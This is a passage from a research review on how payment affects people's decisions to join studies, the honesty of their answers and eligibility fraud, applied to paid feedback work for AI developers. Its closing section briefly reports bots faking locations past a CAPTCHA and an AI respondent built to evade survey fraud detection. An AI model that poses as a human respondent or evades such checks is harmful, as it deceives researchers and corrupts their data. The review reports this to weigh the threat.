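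Singer and Couper then ran a much larger experiment on harms that weren't medical. They showed people eight imaginary invitations to take part in surveys for $10 or $50. Some invitations gave the chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers as one in ten, one in a million or zero, and others didn't mention it. The invitations also described what could happen if someone made that connection. Answers about sex could end a relationship, and answers about money could lead to a fine for cheating on taxes, but answers about leisure would only let friends find out how much television the person watched.

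The analysis covered about 4,600 people who had noticed that the invitations differed. The $50 offers made them more willing to take part and the one-in-ten risk made them less willing, but again the effect of the risk did not differ significantly with the payment. In the first invitation each person saw, the one-in-ten risk lowered average willingness by 0.70 points at $10 and 0.51 points at $50. Across all eight invitations, it lowered willingness by 0.51 points at $10 and 0.63 points at $50. These differences between the payments are in opposite directions, and either could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no sign that people with household incomes below $25,000 were more willing to accept a greater risk for the larger sum.

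Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the social and emotional harms of feedback work. But only 2.9% of the people invited completed the questionnaire, and the interview was hypothetical, so agreeing to it had no consequences. A person who needs $50 today might respond differently to a real offer.

### High pay as a warning

A large payment can also make people more suspicious. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this. According to Relias Media's *High pay*, people read about a study of magnetic brain stimulation that paid either $25 or $1,000, and rated the same procedure as riskier at the higher payment.

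In another of the experiments, people believed the researchers were really recruiting them, and they could read as much about the study as they liked before deciding. Those offered $1,000 for the brain stimulation read for three and a half minutes, compared with one minute for those offered $25, and were more likely to read about who shouldn't take part. The results were similar for readers of a New York Times science blog and for people recruited in Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, which matters because critics worry most about the effect of large payments on poor people.

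People offered $1,000 may have read more before deciding simply because the offer interested them more. Cryder and colleagues think the extra reading shows vigilance, because people read more about the brain stimulation than about a study that only took blood, yet agreed more readily to give blood. This comparison shows that people read more about what worries them, but it doesn't entirely rule out interest as another reason for the extra reading. On either explanation, the money didn't make people avoid reading about the risks.

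Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, found a weaker version of the same pattern among 483 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined sitting on an ethics committee and estimated how many of 1,000 women would suffer side effects from a new Ebola vaccine. They expected 237 on average if the trial paid $10,000 and 170 if it paid $500. These averages leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers in each group, as the researchers had planned in advance. When they included every answer, the effect disappeared. They suspect that many of the people who answered 0 or 1,000 weren't taking the task seriously. That is plausible, but a result that depends on removing a fifth of the answers is not very secure.

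Bentley and Thacker's students didn't rate the better-paid studies as riskier. Hoffart and Scheibehenne suggest that this result may differ from Cryder and colleagues' because the two studies asked about risk differently. Cryder and colleagues asked how risky the study was, while Bentley and Thacker asked about the likelihood and severity of harm and combined the answers.

If people treat pay as a sign of risk, low pay could mislead them too. A contributor might assume that a job reading violent text for $15 an hour can't be very upsetting, because the company would pay more if it were. An ethics committee that cut the rate as a precaution would then make the work look safer than it is.

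### Two trials with real patients

The best evidence about real decisions comes from Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*. They ran two randomised experiments inside medical trials that were already recruiting. One trial compared ways of helping people stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. Each eligible patient received an offer of no money, a smaller sum or a larger sum for joining. In total, 1,296 patients took part in the payment experiments, and this is the share who agreed to join the trials:

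| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking (654 patients) | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital (642 patients) | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

An offer of $500 more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial, while money made no clear difference in the walking trial. The researchers asked patients to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale, and checked whether these ratings had less influence on enrolment among people offered more money. They found no evidence of this in either trial. They also found no evidence that payment influenced patients with lower incomes more strongly, which they would have called an unjust inducement.

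Larger offers had no significant effect on how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it or whether they felt coerced. So the patients didn't take higher pay as a sign of greater risk, as people had in Cryder and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps $500 is too little to arouse suspicion, or perhaps patients judged the risk by the clinic rather than the payment.

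The smoking trial is more informative than the walking trial. Payment barely changed people's decisions in the walking trial, so there was little chance to see whether it changed them for bad reasons.

Halpern told The Hospitalist that researchers now had data to "put to rest any lingering concerns" about moderate payments in low-risk trials. Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, welcomed the data but doubted that they could settle the matter. One of their objections concerns how Halpern and colleagues showed that an effect was absent. Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one, so the researchers decided in advance how large an interaction would count as undue (an odds ratio of 2.0) and checked whether the data ruled it out.

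Ngo and colleagues illustrate what this limit implies. Suppose that 40% of unpaid patients enrol when they think the risk is low (odds of 2 to 3) and 25% when they think it is high (odds of 1 to 3). Thinking the risk is high therefore halves their odds of enrolling. If 40% of paid patients enrol whatever they think of the risk, the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios is exactly 2.0 and the payment is undue. But if 26% of unpaid patients enrolled when they thought the risk was high, instead of 25%, the same payment would be acceptable. Experiments can't show where the limit belongs, because how much lost sensitivity to risk to tolerate is an ethical question.

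The upper ends of the plausible ranges for the interaction were 1.15 and 0.99, well below the limit of 2.0, so a somewhat stricter limit would have led to the same conclusion.

The other objection is that the test covers only one meaning of "undue". Halpern and colleagues tested whether payment weakened the influence of perceived risk on the decision. Other writers worry that payment changes the perception itself, so that a patient judges a dangerous trial to be safe and then reasonably decides to enrol. The main test would not detect this. However, the separate finding that larger offers didn't change perceived risk partly addresses the concern.

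Neither result deals with offers that people can't resist. A smoker might read the whole form, judge the risks correctly and dread the study, then sign because she needs the $500. Al and colleagues argue for limits partly because of people like her. The question about feeling coerced comes closest to testing their view, but it is an imperfect measure because someone who reluctantly takes money may not feel that anybody coerced her.

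Ngo and colleagues doubt that offers of $100 to $500 are large enough to be undue. They think an exorbitant sum, or one that targets the vulnerabilities of the most deprived people, is more likely to be. The two trials therefore provide good evidence that moderate payments for fairly safe studies don't make people overlook risks, but much less evidence about the offers that worry critics most.

### Payment and enrolment gaps

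In a later analysis of the same data, *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared enrolment by race and ethnicity, sex, education and age. The gap in enrolment between Black and White patients was smaller when the trials offered money. The researchers suggest that payment may help people overcome barriers to taking part that are more common among Black patients.

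Someone worried about justice could read the same result as evidence that payment shifts the burdens of research onto a disadvantaged group. But payment didn't have a stronger effect on poorer patients, which gives some reason to prefer the more favourable reading. A narrower gap also means that the results apply to more of the patients who will receive the treatment. The finding needs repeating, because it comes from an additional analysis of trials designed to answer other questions. But it shows that a change in who takes part can make a sample more representative as well as less.

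### Eating insects for money

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) found that higher pay affects how people inform themselves. Ambuehl offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms, silkworm pupae and mole crickets. The students knew about both amounts and knew that chance had decided which one they were offered, so they had no reason to take $30 as a sign that the insects were especially unpleasant. Most of them then chose between two videos, one about why they might want to eat insects and the other about why they might not.

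Of the students offered $3, 81% chose the encouraging video, compared with 89% of those offered $30. This fits what critics of large payments predict, since students who stood to earn more were more likely to look for reasons to say yes. The videos may also have affected whether students accepted the offer. The higher offer raised acceptance by 33 percentage points among students who could choose a video and by 23 points among those who saw none, but the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

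Ambuehl then measured whether people had made bad decisions. After they had committed, he gave them the insects to look at, touch and smell, and asked for the lowest payment they would now accept. If a student had agreed to eat a cricket for $30 but now wanted at least $45, the decision had cost her the equivalent of $15. About a fifth of all decisions at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth at $30. When the payment is larger, it is more often still enough after an unpleasant surprise.

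He also asked whether it could ever make sense to allow the $3 offer but ban the $30 offer, as a cap on payment does. The $3 offer did more good than harm only if a dollar lost by people who accepted counted for less than a quarter as much as a dollar gained. The $30 offer did more harm than good only if a dollar lost counted nearly 11 times as much. No single weight on losses meets both conditions, so none justifies the cap. Someone who gives losses the higher weight should ban the transaction at any price, and everyone else should allow the $30 offer.

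These figures assume that the initial offer didn't influence people's final prices, but it may have. When Ambuehl corrected for this, the $30 offer increased losses as well as gains. A cap on payment still made no sense, because after the correction the $3 offer was unacceptable if losses were given any weight.

Five students, all of whom had accepted $30, refused to eat the insects when the time came and paid a $20 penalty. Five people are too few to show much, particularly as more students had accepted at $30, but Al and colleagues want researchers to watch for this kind of dropout.

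### Why looking for encouragement can be rational

Ambuehl argues that even a perfectly rational person would seek encouragement, though doing so looks like self-deception. Someone with limited time to gather information may accept an offer she should have refused or refuse one she should have accepted. When pay is high, she loses more by wrongly refusing and less by wrongly accepting. It therefore makes sense for her to consult sources that are good at preventing wrong refusals, and their information favors accepting more often.

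A second experiment shows how this works. Ambuehl offered 58 students in Germany between €20 and €80 to take a 50% risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisors. The Bold Advisor always recommended accepting when there would be no loss, and half the time when there would be one. The Cautious Advisor always recommended refusing when there would be a loss, and half the time when there wouldn't.

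Suppose a student keeps the payment whatever happens and does what her advisor recommends. At €20, she would lose €10 on average by following the Bold Advisor and earn €5 by following the Cautious Advisor. At €80, she would earn €35 with the Bold Advisor and €20 with the Cautious Advisor. She should therefore switch to the Bold Advisor when the payment rises, and doing so would not mean the payment had distorted her judgement. In the experiment, the share of students choosing the Bold Advisor rose from 30% at the two lower payments to 47% at the two higher ones.

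However, the students weren't perfectly rational. Their average estimate of their chance of avoiding the loss should have been 50% whatever the payment, but it was 49% at the lower payments and 57% at the higher ones. This overconfidence is a distortion of the kind critics describe. It did little harm in the experiment. Just under 20% of decisions were mistakes at the lower payments and slightly more were at the higher ones, while the gains from accepting grew much larger.

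Ambuehl repeated the experiment with 348 people and smaller stakes. In one version, participants received the payment immediately but any loss three months later, as might happen to a contributor whose distress builds up after the money is spent. Some of the new conditions led to more mistakes, but higher payments didn't make the mistakes much worse, so he again found no case for a cap on payment.

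His results considerably weaken the case against large payments, but they depend on judging a decision by how well off it leaves the person. He assumes that an offer can be undue only if someone thinking clearly would refuse it, which excludes Al and colleagues' reluctant volunteer by definition. He recognises this limit and suggests that later research look at autonomy and consent as well as welfare. He also calls for tests outside the laboratory, since a student deciding whether to eat a cricket for $30 may not think like a woman deciding whether to donate her eggs.

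### Who accepts when learning is hard

Even if each person decides sensibly, higher pay can change which people take part. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022), in *Who Opts In?*, studied this composition effect with a mathematical model and an experiment.

A participant receives a payment of m euros for accepting a gamble. With equal probability, the gamble costs her nothing or costs her €12. Before deciding, she can find out more about which kind it is, but this takes effort. If p is her confidence that it will cost nothing, her average gain from accepting is

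pm + (1 − p)(m − 12) = m − 12(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > (12 − m)/12

So the confidence she needs falls quickly as the payment rises:

| Payment | Result if the gamble is good | Result if it is bad | Confidence needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | gains €2 | loses €10 | 83% |
| €6 | gains €6 | loses €6 | 50% |
| €10 | gains €10 | loses €2 | 17% |

An extreme case shows why this changes who takes part. Suppose 100 people can tell immediately whether their gamble is good, and another 100 can't learn anything about theirs. The informed people accept only good gambles, so about 50 of them take part at any of these payments. The others are always 50% confident that their gamble is good. At €2 that is too low, so they all refuse, and everyone who takes part knows their gamble is good. At €10 it is high enough, so all 100 accept. Of the roughly 150 participants, about two-thirds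 then know nothing about their own gamble, and about a third of all participants will be disappointed.

Most people are in between, able to learn but finding it tiresome to varying degrees. In the model, each person chooses how much to find out, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Higher pay increases participation most among those who find learning hardest, and it leads everyone to accept on weaker evidence. Both effects make disappointment more likely.

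The experiment tested these predictions on 584 students at the University of Cologne. To learn about a gamble, they had to check a list of solved sums such as 23 + 45 = 68. Most of the answers were right if the gamble was good and wrong if it was bad. Some lists had 25 sums and others had 100, and the longer lists had a more even split of right and wrong answers.

Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased acceptance from 40% to just under 55% for the short lists, and from 15% to over 60% for the long ones. The researchers also asked each student what they would charge to check sums, as a measure of how much they disliked doing it. Among students who accepted the long lists, the half who disliked the task more made up 37% at €2 and 53% at €10. For the short lists, their share was almost the same at both payments.

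In another version, the researchers told students how many right and wrong answers were in part of the list and hid the rest, so the students could not gather any more information. The composition effect disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from differences in how people gather information rather than, for example, in their attitude to risk.

The effect on who took part was fairly small by other measures. Averaged over the lists, students who accepted at €10 scored 3.2 percentile points lower on a reasoning test than those who accepted at €2. Compared with the highest-scoring students, the lowest-scoring were about eight percentage points more likely to be disappointed after accepting and about nine points more likely to turn down a gamble that would have paid off.

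Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that payment can conflict with informed consent, because it brings in people who understand less about what they are agreeing to. That seems right, although they need not be foolish. Someone who accepts blindly at €10 gains €4 on average and risks losing only €2. Economists are often satisfied with consent based on a reasonable bet about the consequences, but ethics boards generally require people to understand them.

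With the short lists, where information was easy to get, higher pay hardly changed who took part. This suggests that making information easier to get could reduce the distortion without lowering pay. Easy access to information may also help explain why payment didn't affect patients' understanding in the trials by Halpern and colleagues, where the consent process gave everyone an account of the study.

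### Healthy volunteers in early drug trials

Experiments vary one offer at a time, but people who live partly on research payments choose among many offers. Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019), in *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, interviewed 178 healthy volunteers at seven American clinics that test the safety of new drugs. Many needed the money. Household income was below $25,000 for 46%, and 41% were unemployed or retired. Most had been in studies before, and about a quarter had been in more than ten.

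Although the participants came for the money, they often refused paid studies or procedures. One man turned down $3,000 for a study with a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back, because he feared that a slip would paralyse him. Another wouldn't let researchers cut out a piece of his leg muscle, although he couldn't remember which drug they were testing. Several ruled out categories of drugs, such as those that act on the brain.

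Some volunteers also took high pay as a warning of risk, as people did in Cryder and colleagues' experiments. One wondered why anyone would pay $10,000 for a study unless it was dangerous. Another had joined a $4,000 trial even though she saw the payment as a warning. She mentioned cancer, strokes and heart attacks among its possible effects and said, "they're paying you this much money for a reason". Researchers are supposed to set payments by time and inconvenience rather than risk, but longer studies usually involve more doses, so the volunteers had some reason to link higher pay with greater risk.

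Volunteers guessed at what the consent form left out. One refused any dose above 500 milligrams, although a small dose of one drug can be more dangerous than a large dose of another. Some worried about damage from years of taking part in trials, which consent forms don't cover because each describes a single study. Others relied on what they saw. One man was tempted by a lumbar puncture study after his cousin bought a car with the $8,000 it paid, but the study was full by the time he called. He joined a different study at the same clinic, saw a man from the lumbar puncture group lying motionless and staring at the wall, and decided never to do a lumbar puncture study.

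These interviews suggest that people who need money can still discriminate between offers. But Fisher and colleagues spoke only to people enrolled in a trial at the time, so they were less likely to hear from those who had been hurt, been frightened off or regretted taking part. Volunteers may also remember their refusals more readily than the times they gave in. And luck protected the man with the cousin, who would have signed up if the study had still had a place.

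### From medical trials to feedback work

The experiments suggest that a good hourly rate is unlikely to make contributors overlook a risk they know about. Three features of feedback work make it harder to draw a stronger conclusion.

The harm may be psychological, and people often can't judge well how something will affect them until they experience it. The students in the insect experiment were given a verbal description of what they would eat, and usually a video. Once they could see, touch and smell the insects, the lowest payment they would accept rose or fell by an average of $6.68, more than twice the smaller offer. A contributor who reads that a task "may include sensitive content" knows even less than the students did. A platform could pay people to try a few representative tasks before they decide whether to take part, which would be more useful than a longer warning.

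Improving written information might not change many decisions to take part. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (Parker, Mongelli and colleagues, 2026) combined six British studies covering 27,805 people and found that leaflets improved by testing them on readers made little or no difference to how many people enrolled. The enrolment figures don't measure understanding, so the leaflets could still have improved consent.

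The purpose of the work may also be secret. A patient can ask what a trial is for, but a contributor may not know which company will use her answers or what model they will train. The composition effect depends on some people finding out more than others. If nobody can find out, high pay wouldn't favour slow learners in particular, but it would persuade more people to accept without knowing, including some who would have refused if they had known the client. Contributors couldn't solve this by being more careful, so the remedy has to be disclosure.

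High pay is a less useful warning of risk in feedback work than in drug trials. A volunteer offered $10,000 for a drug trial has reason to suspect danger or a long stay, while a physicist offered $170 an hour for feedback will probably conclude that physicists are scarce. Contributors who get high rates for their expertise may learn to see pay as a poor sign of risk, and then high pay for a job with disturbing material wouldn't put them on their guard.

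Finally, some contributors need the money much more urgently than most of the people in these experiments, such as the students and hospital patients. Neither Singer and Couper nor Halpern and colleagues found that payment had a special effect on people with low incomes, but having a low income in the United States is different from having no other way to pay this week's rent. The volunteers in early drug trials are the closest comparison, but they were interviewed rather than randomly assigned to different payments.

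The evidence from poorer countries is particularly thin. Parker and colleagues reviewed 91 experiments on recruitment to medical trials, some of which tested payment, and all but one took place in high-income countries. Many of the people Jamrozik and Selgelid interviewed about infection studies thought that poverty and local customs could change how volunteers see a payment, though some didn't consider this a reason to withhold it. A company that hires contributors in Nairobi can't assume they will respond to payment as participants did in experiments in Philadelphia or Cologne.

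Singer and Couper recommend that researchers who want to offer unusually large payments for risky studies run a pilot with the people they plan to recruit. A platform could do the same by randomly varying the pay rate for mild and disturbing tasks and recording who accepts. It would also need to vary the number of hours on offer, because all the experiments concern a single decision to join, whereas a contributor decides each day whether to continue. To learn about irresistible offers, it would have to ask people some weeks later whether they had wanted to do the work, and make sure they couldn't lose their next job by answering honestly.

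## Survey experiments on who answers and how truthfully

Even if payment doesn't distort people's decision to take part, it might distort their answers. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, because they also pay people for their opinions. Nobody can mark a respondent wrong for saying she trusts Congress, or a contributor wrong for preferring answer A. But surveys also ask about facts, such as whether someone voted, and researchers can sometimes check those answers against official records, a direct test of honesty that preference labels rarely allow.

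An incentive can affect how many people respond to a survey, who responds, and how carefully and truthfully they answer. Suppose a town surveys its residents about a new park and hears only from keen gardeners. Offering $5 brings in people who don't care about parks, so the sample represents the town better, but the newcomers may tick boxes at random. If the average answer changes, the town can't tell whether the payment changed who answered or how they answered.

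### How many people respond

Caporaso, Mercer and colleagues, in *Monetary Incentives and Response Rates in Household Surveys*, present a meta-analysis of 55 experiments published since 1992. They estimate how many percentage points an incentive adds to the response rate, compared with offering nothing:

| Incentive (2012 dollars) | Mail, paid in advance | Telephone, paid in advance | Telephone, paid on completion | In person |
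|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| $5 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| $10 | 22 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| $50 | 35 | 24 | 8 | 12 |

Each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Some of the figures are extrapolations, because none of the telephone experiments paid more than about $7 in advance or promised less than about $6.

In telephone surveys, paying people in advance is much better at getting them to respond than promising to pay them later, although they can keep the advance payment without answering any questions. Medway's (2012) dissertation, *Beyond Response Rates*, reviews several explanations. People may feel they should return a kindness, or feel uncomfortable keeping money they haven't earned. A promised payment works more like a wage, and people have to trust a stranger to pay it.

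The timing of payments can matter even when the total is the same. *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive* reports that, in a web survey, a first payment of $2 and a second of $3 produced a higher response rate and a more representative sample than a single initial payment of $5. This was true of cash but not of gift cards.

Feedback contributors are almost always paid afterwards, so the smaller effects of promised payments are the closer comparison. Even those effects were measured in people deciding whether to do a stranger a favour, whereas most contributors are looking for paid work.

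*The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013) reviews the research published since 2002. Caporaso and colleagues quote its conclusion that there is "no good evidence for how large an incentive should be", and cite it for mixed findings on how incentives affect who responds and how many questions people skip. Most incentive experiments are designed to raise response rates, so there is much less evidence about the quality of the answers.

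### Who responds

Some of the experiments Medway reviews found that incentives brought in more young people, members of minorities and people with less money or education, while others found no change in who took part. Incentives can also attract people with little interest in the subject. In one mail survey, a $5 payment raised response most among people who were less involved in their communities. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the people brought in answer differently from those who would have responded anyway. Pforr et al. (2015) found that incentives had mixed effects on error caused by who responds in German surveys.

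Medway's own mail experiment separates who answers from how truthfully they answer. She sent a questionnaire to 3,900 registered voters in Maryland and enclosed $5 for 1,100 of them. The money doubled the response rate, from 20.4% to 41.1%, and the paid respondents were younger. She then compared what people said about voting with a commercial database of voting records. These are the results for the 2004 election:

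| | No payment | $5 in advance |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample who had voted | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Respondents who had voted | 65.0% | 52.2% |
| Respondents who said they had voted | 75.3% | 70.0% |

Without payment, voters were more likely than nonvoters to reply, which inflated the estimate of turnout by 14.5 percentage points. False answers inflated it by another 10.3 points. With payment, the error from who replied fell to 3.4 points, but the error from false answers rose to 17.8. The total error fell only from 24.8 points to 21.2, so a researcher who saw just the final estimates would have concluded that payment did very little.

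The paid respondents may have been no less honest. Only non-voters can falsely claim to have voted, and payment brought in more of them. Even if non-voters in both groups had made that claim at the same rate, the error from false answers would have risen to about 14 points. The change in who replied accounts for about half of the increase in 2004. By the same calculation, it accounts for all of a smaller increase in the figures for 2008.

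The reduction in error from who replied was statistically significant for 2004 but not for 2008 or 2010, and the increase in error from false answers wasn't significant for any of the three elections. An earlier experiment by Tourangeau and two colleagues, which Medway describes, found the same pattern. Paying $5 in advance brought in more non-voters, and false reports rose by ten points for one election and five for another, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

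The composition effect could improve feedback data. Like the unpaid survey respondents, people who click a thumbs-up without being paid may care unusually strongly about the product. Payment can bring in people who would never volunteer an opinion. For a developer who wants to know what the public likes, this makes the labels more valid, but only if the people who come for the money resemble the rest of the public.

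### How carefully and truthfully people answer

Medway also used a telephone survey on subjects such as health and politics to test whether payment affects effort. She sent $5 in advance to 2,880 people and nothing to 4,319 others, and 900 people took part. The response rate was 22.8% with payment and 10.9% without.

She checked in several ways whether people were taking shortcuts. For example, she asked how many servings of vegetables they had eaten, but told half of them to leave out carrots, beans and lettuce, an instruction that anyone who wasn't listening would miss. She also reversed the order of the options in some questions to see whether people chose the first or last one they heard.

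Payment made little difference. Paid respondents skipped 2.3% of the questions and unpaid respondents 2.9%. Paid respondents also answered slightly faster, taking 16.1 seconds per question compared with 16.7 for unpaid respondents, which could mean that they were more cooperative or that they took less care. They were no better at following the vegetable instruction and gave open-ended answers of about the same length. Both groups took some kind of shortcut on about a third of the questions.

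The result fits the simple models of feedback contracts, in which a fixed payment may attract people but gives them no reason to take more care. Medway's respondents kept the $5 however badly they answered, so her experiment provides little evidence about performance payments.

Payments conditional on completing a survey have had mixed effects on accuracy. Medway describes a 1979 survey that asked officials and academics in 60 countries about facts such as whether local clinics offered contraceptives. Half of those promised $50 were in the most accurate group, compared with 26% of those promised $25 and 20% of those promised nothing. But people could have looked up such facts, and the money may have attracted respondents who knew more. In a later survey of people who had left drug and alcohol treatment, a promise of $15 improved agreement with clinic records on four of 20 questions and worsened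 it on one. Raising the promise to $25 worsened agreement on two questions and improved it on none.

Payment may also make people more willing to admit embarrassing things. In the Maryland survey, Medway asked coders to rate how sensitive each question was. On the most sensitive third of the questions, paid respondents admitted to undesirable behaviour or attitudes 26.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for unpaid respondents. The difference remained statistically significant after she controlled for age, education, sex and race. This suggests that paid respondents were slightly more honest, although they may also have had more to admit.

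A study in India found a systematic error in the answers of households offered payment. The World Bank's *If you pay your survey respondents* describes how Guy Stecklov, Alexander Weinreb and Gero Carletto surveyed 2,333 home-owning households in two cities. They offered some households $5, about a day's wage for manual work, for completing the interview. These households reported 11.6% less income and 15% fewer assets than the others. The two groups did not differ in assets that the interviewer could see, such as building materials or piped water.

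Payment hardly changed who took part, since 99.9% of the households that were offered money responded, as did 96% of the rest. The differences in reported wealth also appeared in the city where response rates were equal, so they probably came from what people chose to say. Respondents may have hoped looking poor would bring them further help.

The payment also made political opinions more extreme without making them more positive or negative overall. The researchers suspect that paid respondents said what they really felt instead of choosing the easy middle option. If contributors reacted the same way, they might choose "A is much better" more often. A developer who used the full scale might mistake this for a stronger preference.

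Gratitude could be another source of error. Medway cites a mail survey in which people who received cash made more favourable comments about the sponsor. A contributor who feels well treated might likewise rate a company's chatbot too generously. This matters more when contributors score a single answer or compare the company's model with a competitor's than when they compare two of the company's own answers, because goodwill towards the company doesn't favour either of its own answers.

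### Lying to qualify for payment

People can also lie to qualify for a survey. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, measured how often this happens. They invited members of a nationally representative American panel to take a one-minute survey about vaccines, and 2,275 adults responded. The invitation stated the payment, but people learned who was eligible only after they clicked the link.

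The researchers couldn't check whether any one person had lied, so they used a control group to estimate how many had. People in this group qualified for $5 if they had ever had any vaccine, as nearly everyone has. They were then asked whether they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and 52.2% said yes. Their payment didn't depend on this answer, so they had no financial reason to lie. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about 52.2% of every other group should also have had a flu vaccine in that period.

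In the six other groups, the flu question decided who could continue and be paid. Three groups qualified only if they had had the vaccine, and three only if they hadn't. Within each set, one group was offered $5, one $10 and one $20. The researchers estimated dishonesty like this:

share of ineligible people who lied = (share who claimed to qualify − share who really qualified) / share who really didn't qualify

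For example, 63.1% of people said they had had the vaccine when saying so earned them $5. An estimated (63.1 − 52.2) / 47.8, or 22.8%, of those who hadn't had it therefore said they had.

| Payment | Said they were vaccinated, if this qualified them | Ineligible people who lied | Said they were vaccinated, if this disqualified them | Ineligible people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 22.8% | 46.5% | 10.9% |
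| $10 | 62.8% | 22.2% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 10.5% |

The evidence that people lied is strong. At each payment level, the share of people who reported being vaccinated was 15 to 21 percentage points higher when vaccination qualified them for the study than when it disqualified them. Some may have given the qualifying answer to be helpful rather than for the money, but the researchers know of no evidence that people are eager to join unpaid studies they don't qualify for.

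The individual estimates are less certain because they depend on the control group's 52.2%, which could easily be a few points too high or too low. If the true figure were 55%, the two estimates at $5 would be about 18% and 15% instead of 22.8% and 10.9%. So the experiment doesn't show that people are more willing to invent a vaccination than to hide one.

There was no sign that people lied more as the payment rose. But $5 for a one-minute survey is $300 an hour, so even the smallest offer was generous. Anyone willing to lie for money may already have done so at $5. The experiment could also have missed a modest increase in lying, and it can't show what would happen at much larger sums.

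Fernandez Lynch and colleagues also asked three questions about childhood vaccines, and found no clear evidence that people who lied to qualify adjusted their later answers to match the lie. This was a weak test because only about one in six of the people who qualified by reporting a vaccination had lied. Even if all of them had answered the later questions like typical unvaccinated people, the group's average would have moved by only about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

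### Screening people for feedback work

The control group was also offered $5, so the lies at that payment came from making the money depend on the answer. Making it conditional changed the share of people reporting a vaccination by about 11 points in one direction and 6 in the other, while quadrupling the payment hardly changed it. A platform worried about false claims should therefore probably review its screening questions before cutting its pay rates. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues also advise against cutting payment in response to their findings.

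Lying about eligibility does more damage when few applicants are eligible. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a project open only to nurses, and 50 of them are nurses. If 20% of the other 950 lie, 190 impostors join the 50 nurses, and 79% of the people accepted are impostors. In the vaccine survey, about half of the people qualified honestly, so the same rate of lying among the rest would have made only about 17% of those accepted impostors. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues cite Mechanical Turk experiments by Chandler and Paolacci, which also found that people often misrepresent themselves to meet eligibility rules.

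High pay could still increase the number of impostors by changing who applies. The vaccine survey went only to a fixed panel, whereas anyone can answer an online advertisement. If a higher rate doubled the number of applicants who weren't nurses, it would double the number of impostors, even if each applicant was no more likely to lie.

A platform could ask all applicants to choose their occupation from a long list before it reveals which one it needs. It could also pay everyone a small fee for completing the screening, though those who qualify would still earn more. For a nurse, checking a licence would be more reliable than either. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues recommend objective evidence of eligibility wherever possible. *Designing and using incentives to support recruitment and retention in clinical trials* (Parkinson, Meacock and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers planning an incentive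 to ask whether they can easily check who meets the exclusion criteria.

Eligibility is harder to verify objectively when a project wants people with certain opinions or experiences. If a developer needs labels from religious conservatives, for example, no document can prove that a contributor is one. Contributors who pretend to be religious conservatives may choose the answers they imagine a conservative would like, and the reward model would then learn a stereotype of conservative preferences.

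The comparison with surveys is weakest when a contributor depends on the work. The people in the vaccine survey could gain at most $20 and had no reason to fear being caught. Someone who invents a nursing licence might gain months of income, but could also lose her account and her unpaid earnings. The survey can't show whether the larger gain or the larger risk would matter more. She would also have to keep up the pretence through hundreds of tasks, so the platform would have more chances to notice, but she could also spoil more of the data.

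Most of the survey experiments compare a small payment with none, whereas a platform has to choose between, say, $15 and $40 an hour for people who wouldn't work for nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of making pay conditional than about the right rate.

### Bots and organised fraud

Some false responses don't come from people. *Digital Deception* (Frank‐Ito, Eldridge and Matthews, 2026) describes a survey that the researchers' team ran through social media in 2021 and tried to repeat in 2025. The first survey entered participants in a draw for 110 payments of $75 and produced more than 300 usable responses, with no visible fraud. The second offered 280 payments of $30 and received over 2,000 responses in a day, most of them fraudulent.

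The researchers stopped the survey and added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, but hundreds of invalid responses arrived within an hour. They then limited the survey to one state and added a question about the county they were studying. Within about 15 minutes, bots were faking their location and answering the question correctly. The team eventually judged the data unusable.

The size of the prizes doesn't explain the difference. The total on offer was almost the same in both years ($8,250 and $8,400), and each prize was smaller in 2025. Better automation is a more likely cause, although comparing two surveys four years apart can't prove it. The 2021 survey also had no formal protection against bots, so it may have contained undetected fraud.

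Removing payment would discourage fraud but also drive away real people. Frank‐Ito and colleagues cite a 2024 study that advertised a survey with different incentives. The $15 incentive took 17 hours and $339 of advertising to get 142 genuine responses. The $5 incentive took 39 hours and $864 to get 148, and offering no payment produced only 24 after 60 hours and $1,398. The $5 incentive was slower than the $15 one but cheapest overall, at about $11 per genuine response including the incentive, compared with $17 for the $15 incentive and $58 for no payment.

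Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI poses to online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection. He concludes that a coherent response can no longer be assumed to come from a human. In a reply, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that such warnings are overstated and confuse different risks. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to respondents, and another used to advise it. These ties are a reason for caution, but showing that AI can fake survey responses doesn't show how often this happens. The rate may also be lower on a panel that verifies its members than in a survey that anyone can open through a link.

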